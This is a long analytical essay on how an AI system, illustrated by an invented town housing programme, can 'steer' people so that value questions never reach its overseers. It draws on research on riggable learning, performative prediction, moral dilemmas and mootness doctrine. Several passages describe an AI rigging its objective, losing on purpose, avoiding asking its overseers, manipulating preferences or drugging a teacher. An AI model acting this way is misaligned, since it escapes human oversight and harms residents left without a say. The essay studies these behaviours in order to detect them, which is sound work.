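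| The child's belief | What its choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it does not know on which career | Nothing, as both would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | It can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It selects the objective | Riggable |

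When the parents answer independently, the child cannot favour either career by choosing whom to ask, because the odds are even either way. But in some possible environments, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, so the career the child becomes certain it should pursue depends on which parent it asks. No fact about such an environment determines which career is right, so no rule η can reproduce what the child learns.

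### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it will play one side and be rewarded if the other wins. It has an even chance of each reward function whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses deliberately.

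Requiring the process to be uninfluenceable does not rule this out. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and the two lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the career example with independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the counterpart sets the objective to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, so the child is penalized for succeeding as a doctor. By the same theorem, some uninfluenceable process would make the chess agent lose its games on purpose. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the objective depends on facts outside the agent's control, but the designers must still make it depend on the right facts in the right way.

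An unriggable process also allows the agent to stay ignorant of its objective. *learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI whose objective depends on how a coin has already landed. If the AI looks at the coin, it becomes certain of its objective. If it doesn't, it still considers the two possible objectives equally likely. The expected reward function is the same in both cases, so unriggability does not require the AI to look.

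### Giving up reward on every objective

A riggable learner can behave more strangely. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking its mother reduces its reward by 1 whichever career it ends up wanting. The banker reward function assigns 9 to asking the mother and 10 to asking the father, while the doctor reward function assigns 0 and 1, so asking the father is better under both.

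The child still asks its mother because it maximizes the reward it will get under whichever objective it ends up with, which is 9 if it asks her and 1 if it asks its father. It therefore has an incentive to acquire the objective that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss on all its possible objectives in this way. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the optimal agent accept such a loss.

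Procedures that sound sensible can still be riggable. In another example from the same post, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can consult two guards, one of whom always lies. It investigates until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then adopts that guard's answer as its objective. Suppose it is 98% sure and expects the truthful guard to say "cake", but death would be easier to provide. It then does better to stop investigating before it reaches 99%. If it is powerful enough, it could instead take control of the guard and force the other answer.

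### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested several versions of the career example in a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with a pile of money directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move subtracts 0.1. If the agent has asked neither parent, it gives each objective a weight of one half.

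They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* learner, whose objective is whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. They give the example of an AI told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. This AI can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that somebody would have written had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by forging a message, because a forgery is not evidence of what that person would have written. In the grid, the default policy is to walk east to the mother, so the counterfactual learner's objective is whatever the mother would say.

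The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning and scored both by the mother's answer.

| What the agent believes the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
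| The parents agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With the first belief, both agents know in advance that the mother will say "banker", so the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. The standard agent's objective changes only when it actually asks, so it walks to the mother, hears what it already knew, and walks back, losing 0.4 in reward on the trip.

If both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it counts the money at half its value of 10, so taking it at once seems to be worth 4.9. Asking would leave it with only the doctor's objective, which is worth at most 1. The agent therefore takes the money, which is worth nothing to a doctor, so its true score is just the penalty for one step. The counterfactual learner collects the stethoscope.

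When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. It loses when he disagrees with the mother, whose answer the researchers treat as correct. They could have made the father's answer the correct one by sending the default policy west. The counterfactual construction prevents the agent's later actions from changing the objective, but whoever writes the default policy still decides which parent's answer is correct.

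These runs use a toy model in which the researchers chose how answers change the objective. They show that an ordinary training method finds the behaviour the theory predicts. The agent that stays away from its parents comes closest to an AI that would rather not hear a ruling. But it isn't steering the world, because the parents still have their opinion and anyone else can ask them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

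In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, since people would react to a published forecast and change the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as well as Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication, provided people's reactions vary smoothly with what it predicts. They considered a single published number. Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person.

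Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results once a model θ is in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average *loss*, or error, on data drawn from D. The *performative risk*, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), is the average loss on the people the model has affected. If θ replaces a model φ, the earlier split of a firm's error into learning and steering becomes

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

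Learning reduces the first term. The bracketed term is the effect of steering, and it is negative if people have become easier for θ to predict. Hardt and colleagues call the equation a tautology because it holds for any two models.

### An inaccurate forecast that scores better

An invented example shows that the two parts can conflict. The housing programme publishes a forecast, θ, of the share of applicants who will request a large house. A low forecast discourages such requests because people assume the town will build few large houses. Suppose the actual share is 0.1 + 0.5θ. The programme's loss for each applicant is (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the applicant requests a large house and 0 otherwise.

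| Forecast | Actual share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The forecast of 0.2 comes true exactly. But the forecast of 0 has a lower loss, although it is wrong, because it leaves fewer people asking for something unusual. Taking 0.2 as the current forecast φ and 0 as its replacement θ, the equation gives

0.10 = 0.20 + [0.10 − 0.20].

For applicants as they behave today, the new forecast is worse than the old one, with a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.16. Steering then reduces the loss by 0.10, to 0.10, which is lower than the old forecast's loss. A programme judged by this loss would therefore score better with the forecast that describes the town's current applicants less accurately.

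If the programme retrains only by adopting last year's actual share as this year's forecast, its forecast moves from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.25, and approaches 0.2. It would choose 0 only if it compared forecasts by what happens after they are published. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, 0.2 is the stable model and 0 is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the lowest risk once people have reacted.

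The split also depends on which model the analyst treats as φ. Suppose the forecast has been 0 for years, and an auditor takes the present town as the starting point. Then φ and θ are the same, the bracket is zero, and the whole loss of 0.10 belongs to the first term. The calculation omits the steering because it happened before the auditor's starting point. The auditor would need to know how people behaved earlier to find it, so this is partly a problem of detection.

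### Steering that people want

A negative bracket is not a sign of wrongdoing. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) considers the early-warning systems that American school districts use to identify pupils who may not graduate. If a system correctly identifies a pupil at risk and extra help then enables the pupil to graduate, the prediction looks wrong. A district that wanted only accurate predictions would have reason to withhold the help.

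Kim and Perdomo compare two losses. Let y be 1 if a pupil graduates and 0 if not, and ŷ be the prediction. The loss (ŷ − y)² is low when the prediction is accurate, whether or not the pupil graduates. The loss 1 − y does not contain the prediction, so the only way to reduce it is to get more pupils to graduate. An AI with this loss is only steering, in the statistical sense, and most parents would want it to succeed.

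They also show that it is possible to learn how people respond without committing to an objective. They prove that a single model of manageable size can lead to near-optimal decisions for many different losses, including losses that favour opposite outcomes. An algorithm can learn such a model from data on randomly assigned decisions. A school board could then compare the consequences of several goals before choosing one. But the result covers only cases where a decision changes what happens to a person without changing the person's characteristics or who turns up. It doesn't cover a housing programme that discourages some groups from applying, because that changes who turns up.

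### Changing people makes them harder to learn about

A system that changes people also makes some of its evidence about them less reliable. Rodemann and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much larger a model's error can be in the wider population than in the sample it trained on. One part of the limit comes from chance in sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. The other part grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model's predictions. If people respond strongly enough, this second part also grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

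To illustrate the formula, they used German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The records of 1,816 of them, about 3%, changed within 14 days. Treating these changes as responses to a job centre's predictions gives a limit of about 0.30, in units of the model's loss. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the changed records for 0.29. They also simulated giving job training that always worked to between 1% and 50% of the unemployed. The guarantee for the model's predictions became weaker as the training helped more people.

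These figures are worst-case limits and do not measure the errors of a real job centre. They also don't imply that an agency should avoid helping people in order to keep its data clean. Rodemann and colleagues find that changed samples remain useful for estimating how the wider population will respond. They advise keeping the original model for predictions about new people and using the later data to estimate the model's own effect.

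The trade-off discourages an AI from steering only if the AI will still need to know what people value. A programme that can build only one-person flats will not need to know this.

### The housing programme under both definitions

Neither theory was designed to define steering in the sense of making value questions rarer, and the housing example shows where each falls short. Suppose the council votes on whether friends count as a household before anyone switches the programme on, and seals the result in an envelope. The programme may open the envelope, but doing so causes delay and uses staff time, which together count as a loss of 2. It assigns equal probability to the two results. It cannot alter the vote, so its learning process is uninfluenceable.

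With the same figures as before, the programme scores 8 if it opens the envelope and 9 if it withdraws large homes, whichever way the council voted. So it withdraws large homes and leaves the envelope shut, and the vote is unchanged but no longer affects anything.

This result follows necessarily from the theorem about giving up reward. An optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts less reward under every one of its possible objectives. Opening the envelope is worth at most 8 under both objectives, so the same property that stops the child from giving up reward to become a banker requires the programme to steer. Residents still lose 6, but neither objective includes their loss. An uninfluenceable process limits how probability moves between the objectives on the AI's list, but it doesn't affect what the list leaves out.

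A penalty for asking is enough to produce this behaviour, and a penalty for uncertainty can be too, depending on what it measures. Suppose developers deduct points for as long as the programme has not settled on an objective. Building flats would not stop the deductions, because both results of the sealed vote remain equally likely until somebody opens the envelope, so the programme has a reason to ask. If developers instead deduct points whenever its possible objectives would lead to different decisions on a pending application, the programme can avoid the penalty by ensuring that no group applies. The second penalty sounds just as reasonable, and an office that tracks unresolved cases already uses something like it.

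A reader commenting on *learning and manipulating learning* makes a related criticism with a more drastic example, in which an AI is certain from the start that its objective is to make its human teacher smile. Nothing the AI does can alter this objective, so the process passes the formal test, yet the AI has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter would still like AIs to have this property but thinks it is probably a dead end by itself. He or she suggests adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the world, which the AI is free to change.

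Performative prediction captures what the housing programme did, because the mix of applicants has changed. But it cannot distinguish deliberate avoidance from an accident, and it assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as an error. Data can be used to check a prediction about whether four friends will apply, but not to decide whether they ought to count as a household.

| What the programme does | Changes the ruling it can expect | Changes which cases arise | Steering |
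|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the council's recorded view | No | No | No |
| Sends the council a slanted report | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes a forecast that happens to discourage groups | No | Yes | No |
| Withdraws large homes to avoid a ruling | No | Yes | Yes |

An analyst can use the theory of rigging to identify the slanted report, and performative prediction to identify the discouraging forecast and the withdrawn homes. To tell the forecast and the withdrawn homes apart, the analyst also needs to know why the programme acted. Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives was meant to help with this.

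### When there is no answer to find

Both theories work best when there is already a fact to find out, such as a sealed vote or the mother's opinion. Councillors who are still making up their minds about shared households have no settled view to report.

Suppose the councillors would accept the friends as a household if they first met the four applicants, but would refuse if they first heard from neighbours of a noisy shared house. Both tendencies are facts about the councillors, just as it can be a fact that one parent would say "banker" and the other "doctor", but neither is the council's real view. An AI that adopts whatever the council decides can therefore choose the decision by setting the agenda, which makes the process riggable.

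A counterfactual objective would remove that power. The designers could tell the AI to follow the ruling that the council would have made under some standard procedure, such as hearing the applicants first. This makes the process uninfluenceable, but the designers then determine the answer by choosing the order of speakers. The AI would also have to predict a debate that never took place. If it acted on its prediction, the town would get a policy on households even though no councillor had made up their mind about it.

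*learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that observable facts do not establish what people prefer without assumptions about how the two are related, much as David Hume argued that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. The post describes people's true preferences as ill-defined and arguably nonexistent. On that view, a well-behaved learning process can be guaranteed to depend on the world and still depend on assumptions that somebody had to choose.

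Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about preferences that change over time. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single course of action is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. For example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant may understand both requests perfectly and still not know whether to follow the earlier or the later one.

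Holding on to a person's earlier preferences avoids one kind of influence, but it can also keep the person from changing. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem, which they call *reward lock-in*, with a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie values at the outset and then pursues that. If Charlie starts out approving of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them on his own. The learning process is well protected, since nothing the chatbot does can change the preferences it recorded at the start, but the chatbot still holds Charlie to those preferences.

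Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should do for someone whose preferences can change. Every definition either gave the AI reasons to influence the person in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that in many situations it could only do nothing. They also show that mathematics cannot always identify the right definition, because the same equations can describe an influence that seems sinister in one scenario and welcome in another. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

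Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. This matters a great deal for an AI that asks for rulings, because leaving gaps in its objective was attractive on the grounds that people could fill them later, with a real case in front of them. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

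An open council debate would probably fail the strict test. Suppose the programme refers the four friends' application to the council, members change their minds after hearing from residents, and they agree on a rule none of them had in mind beforehand. The result depends partly on which case the programme sent and when, so the process is riggable. A programme that builds only flats and leaves a sealed vote unopened passes the test, even though it denies the residents any say.

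## When making a question disappear is legitimate

The formal conditions for honest learning don't determine when an AI may keep a question from coming up. People do this constantly, often for good reasons. For example, a hospital that buys a second ventilator no longer has to choose between two patients who need one. The purchase *makes the question moot*, meaning it changes circumstances so that the question no longer needs an answer. Nobody would accuse the hospital of dodging the question.

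### The case for preventing dilemmas

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argues in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that their obligations conflict less often. She starts from moral dilemmas, in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Greenspan (1983), discussing the paper, gives the example of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients who need him equally, but cannot save both.

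Marcus argues that a moral code can be consistent even if it leads to dilemmas. Many philosophers have thought that such a code must contradict itself and should be amended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes her definition, on which rules are consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable", whatever happens in that world. Her example is a two-player card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red king meets a black four, but some shuffles never bring such cards together, and then the same rules work. Similarly, the doctor's rule that he should save lives is sound, and he faces a dilemma because he can't treat both patients at once.

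Marcus also holds that the duty a person fails to perform in a dilemma remains in force, so that person may properly feel guilty about it. Johnson explains in a master's thesis at McMaster University how Marcus's practical advice follows. If the rules are sound, people should change the circumstances that made the duties collide instead of amending the rules. Marcus calls dilemmas "data of a kind", which people should take into account in their future conduct.

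Johnson finds her case for dilemmas circular because it uses the dilemmas to establish the guilt and the guilt to establish the dilemmas. Other critics say regret explains the same feelings. The Encyclopedia describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she caused but can justifiably believe she did nothing wrong. This dispute matters little for prevention, since both sides would want the army to send more anaesthetic.

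Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating two questions. In her terms, the obvious question is what to do, and the tragic question is whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question by ranking the options, but the top-ranked option may still wrong somebody. Nussbaum argues that facing the tragic question is valuable because it helps people think about how to design a society in which such choices come up less often.

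In Sophocles's play, for example, Antigone must either leave her brother unburied or disobey the ruler of her city. Nussbaum, following Hegel, argues that a state can spare its citizens such a choice by making room for their religious duties. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) she gives a modern case. Poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's labour. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that helped make up for the lost wages, so more parents could both feed and educate their children.

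Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, offers a different account of why people want to get rid of dilemmas. He argues that moral deliberation proceeds on the assumption that every apparent dilemma has a resolution, much as scientists, in Kant's view, assume that their theories can be unified. He takes no position on whether real dilemmas exist. On his account, someone who fails to find a resolution has not shown that there is none, so the inquiry is unfinished. A change of circumstances can spare people a painful choice, but it leaves the dilemma unresolved, and they may be less likely to return to it.

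Marcus and Nussbaum both write about people who have noticed a conflict and care about both sides. Kerala's officials, for example, knew what the parents wanted for their children. An AI that prevents a question before anyone has raised it acts without anyone having noticed the conflict, and deprives people of what Marcus calls data. If no group of friends ever applies for a house, the council has no such applications to learn from when it plans the next estate.

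### Two ways to end a shortage

Marcus's definition of consistency can be satisfied by excluding people from a rule's scope. A hospital could end the doctor's dilemma by hiring a second doctor or by locking the door after the first patient arrives. Either way, the doctor can obey the rule that he should save every patient in his care, but locking the door achieves this only because the rule no longer applies to the person outside. Marcus would not accept the locked door, since she says that our interest in moral life is in doing the right thing and not merely in having a game we can play. But a system that measured only how often its rules conflicted would rate both solutions equally.

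Organ transplants raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two regions each have 100 patients who could benefit from a new kidney but only 60 kidneys, so a committee in each region has to decide who goes without. The first region persuades more people to donate and obtains 100 kidneys. The second stops telling 40 of the patients that they qualify for a transplant, so they lose the treatment without knowing that anyone decided against them. Both regions can then report that everyone on the list received a kidney and that the committee has no hard cases left.

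The number of claims can also fall for a good reason. A third region might treat diabetes and high blood pressure so well that only 60 people need a kidney. Its figures would look the same as those of the region that kept patients uninformed. To tell the two regions apart, an inspector would have to find out what happened to the other 40 people.

The invented town has a similar choice. It could build pairs of flats with a connecting door, which would suit four friends, a large family or two couples. With enough of these, the programme could house everyone, whether or not friends count as a household. Adopting a rule that admits only one kind of household would also remove the question from the town's files.

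The better solution, connecting doors, lets the council allocate homes without deciding whether the four friends count as a household. But if one of them dies, the council will still have to decide whether the others may keep the home, as a widow could. Some groups may also want the town to recognise them as a household for its own sake. An AI would therefore be wrong to record the question as closed.

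### Tests, and where they fail

Steering leaves people better off than asking only when k + L is less than c. L is the loss that the AI's score doesn't count, so anyone judging a change has to look for signs of it elsewhere.

One test is whether the affected people keep the options they were arguing about. Providing more kidneys passes this test, but removing large houses from the town's list does not. The test is too strict in some harmless cases. Two sisters who both want their mother's piano might agree to sell it and divide the money. Neither can then have the piano, but they have done nothing wrong, because both chose to give it up. The test can also be too lenient. The town could keep large houses on its list with a ten-year wait, and that would pass the test even though the friends couldn't get one for ten years.

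An inspector could also ask whether the change resolved the conflict or removed one side of it. In Kerala, the change preserved both schooling and the family's income. Johnson describes a contrasting case that Nussbaum discusses in an earlier work. In a play by Aeschylus, Eteocles must defend his city against his own brother. Once he decides to fight, he feels no reluctance, and the Chorus reproaches him for it. He has ended the conflict in his own mind by ceasing to recognise his brother's claim on him.

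Removing one side does further harm when nobody notices the removal, because nobody can then make amends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from W. D. Ross in which a person who breaks a small promise so that she can help someone in need should make it up to the person she let down. Likewise, a council that rules against the four friends can explain its decision and help them find something else, but it can't do that for people who never applied.

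Sometimes, however, it is legitimate for a conflict to end because one side is gone. Suppose the only opposition to shared houses comes from neighbours who want to keep out a religious minority. If those neighbours moved away, few people would think the town owed them a compromise. But making this exception requires judging that the neighbours' claim has no weight, which is a value judgment. An AI therefore could not apply the test by itself without making the kind of judgment it was supposed to ask for.

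Another test is whether the people entitled to decide the question would accept the change if they knew its purpose. Immanuel Kant similarly argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret. If a programme told the council "we are withdrawing large homes so that you never have to vote on households", the council would probably refuse at once.

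Councillors facing an election might say yes to avoid a quarrel about households, but they are not the people who would lose a home. Their consent isn't enough when someone else bears the loss. It also matters whether the AI asks them or only predicts their reply, since an AI that gains from a "yes" has a reason to expect one. Asking permission can be much quicker than asking for a full ruling. If asking permission subtracted 0.5 from the programme's score in the earlier example, a programme with permission to withdraw large homes would score 8.5, compared with 8 if it requested a ruling. The council would then have decided for itself to leave the question of households alone for now, and residents could hold it responsible.

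Reversibility seems a sensible requirement because it lets people correct mistakes, but some good changes are meant to last. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980, ended a long and bitter argument about whether governments could compel people to be vaccinated against it, and hardly anyone would want the disease back. A change can also be reversible in principle while its effects accumulate. If the town suspends the building of large homes for one year and renews the suspension every year, it can always stop, but the friends will have moved away.

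In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider whether an institution run by AI systems as capable as people could keep pursuing a fixed set of values for millions of years. One threat is a novel situation in which its values give no clear answer. The institution could restore an unaltered copy of an early AI system, tell it about the situation, and ask for its judgement. It could also restore several copies, inform each differently, and let them discuss the case. A sufficiently conservative institution could instead prevent its AI systems from encountering such situations. In the most extreme case, they suggest, it could halt technological and social progress altogether to avoid any situation that the original values do not clearly cover.

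This is almost exactly what this report means by steering, on the scale of a civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be feasible, without predicting that anyone will do it. They also acknowledge that stagnation could shorten the institution's life, for example by keeping it on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Even the milder method of asking restored copies would leave living people without a say, because the copies represent the institution's original values.

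Developers can also check whether the AI's score gains from the silence. This is the easiest test to apply because they can examine the score, but the result is weak evidence about legitimacy. A hospital saves its committee's time whether it has plenty of kidneys or a shortened list. Residents can also lose out as a side effect, in which case the AI's score may gain nothing from their silence. A gain is better treated as a reason for suspicion. Someone who benefits when a question goes away should have to show that it went away for a good reason, and courts already have a rule of this kind.

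### Defendants who stop just in time

US federal courts may decide only live disputes. If a dispute ends before judgment, the case is *moot* and the court normally dismisses it. A defendant who expects to lose could stop the conduct that led to the lawsuit, wait for the dismissal, and then start again. Under the *voluntary cessation* doctrine, a defendant's decision to stop does not by itself end the case.

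*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2000, concerned a waste incinerator in South Carolina. Its operator, Laidlaw, had a permit to discharge treated water into a river but exceeded the permit's mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. In April 1992, environmental groups gave the required 60 days' notice that they would sue. Laidlaw's lawyer then asked the state regulator to sue Laidlaw first, because a state lawsuit could block the groups' lawsuit. He drafted the complaint against his own client, and Laidlaw paid the filing fee. The regulator and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period.

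The trial court let the environmental groups sue anyway, after finding that the state had not pursued its case diligently. The court later imposed a $405,800 penalty. By then the company had been largely complying with its permit for years, and an appeals court declared the case moot. The company closed the plant while the case was on its way to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. A defendant who claims that its own change of conduct has made a case moot must make it absolutely clear that the wrongful behaviour could not reasonably be expected to recur. Even the closure did not automatically meet that standard, because the company had kept its permit and the parties disagreed about what the closure meant. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the closure was enough.

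*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) applied the same rule to the government. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents had told him he was on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights, and had offered to help remove him if he informed on his mosque. He refused, and in 2013 he sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and asked the court to dismiss the case. It later submitted a declaration that he would not be put back on the list based on the information then available.

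The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was not enough. The declaration did not rule out the government listing him again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. His several years off the list did not settle the matter either. At this stage the Court was assuming that Fikre's allegations were true, and it left open the possibility that the government could prove the case moot later.

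A town could adopt the same burden of proof. Suppose group applications used to lower the programme's score, the programme withdrew large homes, and the applications then stopped. The council could treat the question of households as open until the programme's operator showed that groups had lost interest for other reasons or could get suitable homes elsewhere. The lack of applications would not be enough evidence, for the same reason that Fikre's years off the list were not.

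But the comparison fails in one important respect. Voluntary cessation protects someone who has already filed a lawsuit, while someone who wants to file one must first show a concrete injury of their own. A steering AI acts before the friends apply, so nobody yet has a case to protect. The nearest parallel in *Laidlaw* is the company's arrangement with the regulator, which was meant to prevent the groups' case from starting. It failed because the groups had announced their lawsuit in advance and a judge could examine the dates.

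Courts are suspicious when a defendant stops polluting, even though this gives the claimants much of what they asked for. An AI that withdraws large homes does the opposite of what the friends would have asked for. But a court case requires a claim that someone broke the law, and a town breaks no law by building flats. Judges look for a wrong that might happen again, while the council would have to ask whether it still has a decision to make.

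### Settling the inconvenient cases

Parties can also avoid an unwelcome ruling by paying the other side to drop its claim. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained who gains from this by distinguishing *one-shotters*, such as a person injured in a car accident, from *repeat players*, such as an insurance company that handles thousands of similar claims. The injured person cares mostly about the money at stake in one case, while the insurer also cares about the rule a judge might set, because that rule will govern later claims.

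A repeat player can therefore settle the cases in which it expects an unfavourable rule and fight the ones it expects to win. A one-shotter will usually accept a good offer, since a precedent is of little use to someone who will never be in court again. Galanter concludes that we should expect precedent to favour repeat players over time, even if every judge is fair. He called his essay a set of speculations, and he bases this part on incentives rather than measurements.

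An AI that handles every application in a town is a repeat player, and nearly all the applicants are one-shotters. Suppose the council would approve 10 of the next 20 group applications and refuse the other 10, and the AI can predict which. It offers the 10 likely winners adjoining flats on good terms, and they withdraw their applications. It refers the other 10 to the council, which refuses them all.

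Everyone who accepted an offer is satisfied and knew what they were agreeing to, so the settlements would pass most of the tests if an inspector looked only at those groups. Later applicants lose out because they find a record of ten refusals and no approvals. If the programme adds each ruling to its past cases, as it is supposed to, it will also learn that the council opposes shared households, though the council was evenly divided between the two kinds of case. No ruling in the record is false, and the programme has not persuaded anyone of anything.

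Forbidding such settlements would be unfair to the friends, who may need a home now and not want to be a test case. Courts generally let people settle because the claim belongs to them. But whether friends count as a household also matters to people outside the settlement. The programme could give the friends their flats without making them wait for a ruling, and still send the council a description of the case so that it can settle the question for later applicants.

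### Approval that the change itself produced

All these tests rely on someone's judgement of the change, and the change may have produced that judgement. This can happen through adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available. Suppose 70 of the town's 100 tenants object to a plan that would move everyone into one-person flats. A year after the move, 90 of the 100 sincerely approve. They enjoy the quiet and cannot imagine having wanted anything else.

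The tenants' later approval doesn't show that the programme knew best. Suppose it could instead have moved everyone into shared houses, that 70 tenants would have objected to that too, and that 90 would have approved a year later because they had come to love the company. In that case, later approval is no reason to choose flats over shared houses, because both would have produced the same amount of it. If the programme chose flats to spare itself some council meetings, the tenants' later happiness doesn't justify that choice.

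Asking in advance avoids part of this difficulty. Ashton and Franklin note that people have *preference-change preferences*, meaning views about what may change their tastes and how. Most people welcome changes that come from their own experience and study. Ashton and Franklin count a change as manipulation if an outsider deliberately causes it without the person's permission, even if the person knows it is happening and how it works. By this standard, the programme manipulated the 70 tenants who objected, whatever they say now.

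But advance permission is a poor guide when people can't know what they are agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Someone who has never shared a house may refuse to because they don't know what it is like. Parents send reluctant children to school, and many former addicts are grateful to relatives who pushed them into treatment. A strict rule of prior consent would forbid these things along with the flats.

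The philosopher John Christman suggested in 1991 that we judge a preference by how it developed. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. This test allows for the influence of a good teacher whose pupil could watch every step. It works less well if the process also changes how the person feels about such processes. For example, a tenant who has learned to trust the programme's advice may look back over the year and find nothing to object to.

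Comparing people who took different paths gives some independent evidence. Adults who missed school often wish they had gone, and those who went seldom regret it, so approval of schooling does not come only from the people it shaped. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are those who have experienced both. If tenants in flats prefer flats and tenants in shared houses prefer sharing, each group has probably just grown used to what it has. The case for flats is much stronger if most people who have tried both choose flats.

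The town can make this comparison only while people live in both kinds of home. Once everyone has spent years in a one-person flat, the programme may be able to document their approval in detail, but the town will have no tenants who have lived any other way.

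## How steering could be detected

A town can judge whether a change was legitimate only if it knows about the change. The most obvious sign of steering is that a housing programme refers fewer cases to the council, but this also happens when the programme has learned from the council's rulings. Someone who sees only the number of referrals can't tell whether the programme has learned from the rulings or has withdrawn large homes to keep groups from applying.

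An auditor would need to find out whether the programme changed which cases arise, whether it gained from doing so, and how much influence it has over people. Some methods exist for each, but researchers have tried few of them outside toy problems.

### Replaying old cases

In an invented example, the programme referred 200 of its 1,000 housing cases in its first year, and it now refers 40 out of 1,000. To find out why, an auditor runs today's version of the programme on the 1,000 first-year cases and on 1,000 recent cases from a similar town that has never used it.

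| Version of the programme | Cases | Referred |
|---|---|---|
| First year's | This town, first year | 200 |
| Today's | This town, first year | 160 |
| Today's | Similar town, now | 130 |
| Today's | This town, now | 40 |

On the first-year cases, today's version refers 40 fewer than the original did. The cases are the same, so the auditor attributes those 40 to learning. Today's version refers another 30 fewer in the similar town. The programme has had no influence there, so the auditor puts this down to outside changes, such as a new national law on shared leases. That leaves 90 cases, which the auditor attributes to the programme's effect on the town:

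200 − 40 = (200 − 160) + (160 − 130) + (130 − 40) = 40 + 30 + 90

This resembles the earlier split of a firm's error into learning and steering, with an added term for changes that would have happened anyway. Without the similar town, the auditor would have blamed the programme for all 120 cases that learning doesn't explain. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call outside changes *exogenous* and those that a model causes *endogenous*. For a hospital, an ageing population is exogenous. A system that sorts patients by urgency may cause endogenous change if it alters which patients arrive and when.

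The result depends on several assumptions, including that the old records contain whatever made a case hard to settle. If the first-year forms had no space for the people an applicant wanted to live with, today's programme will process four single applicants and refer none of them.

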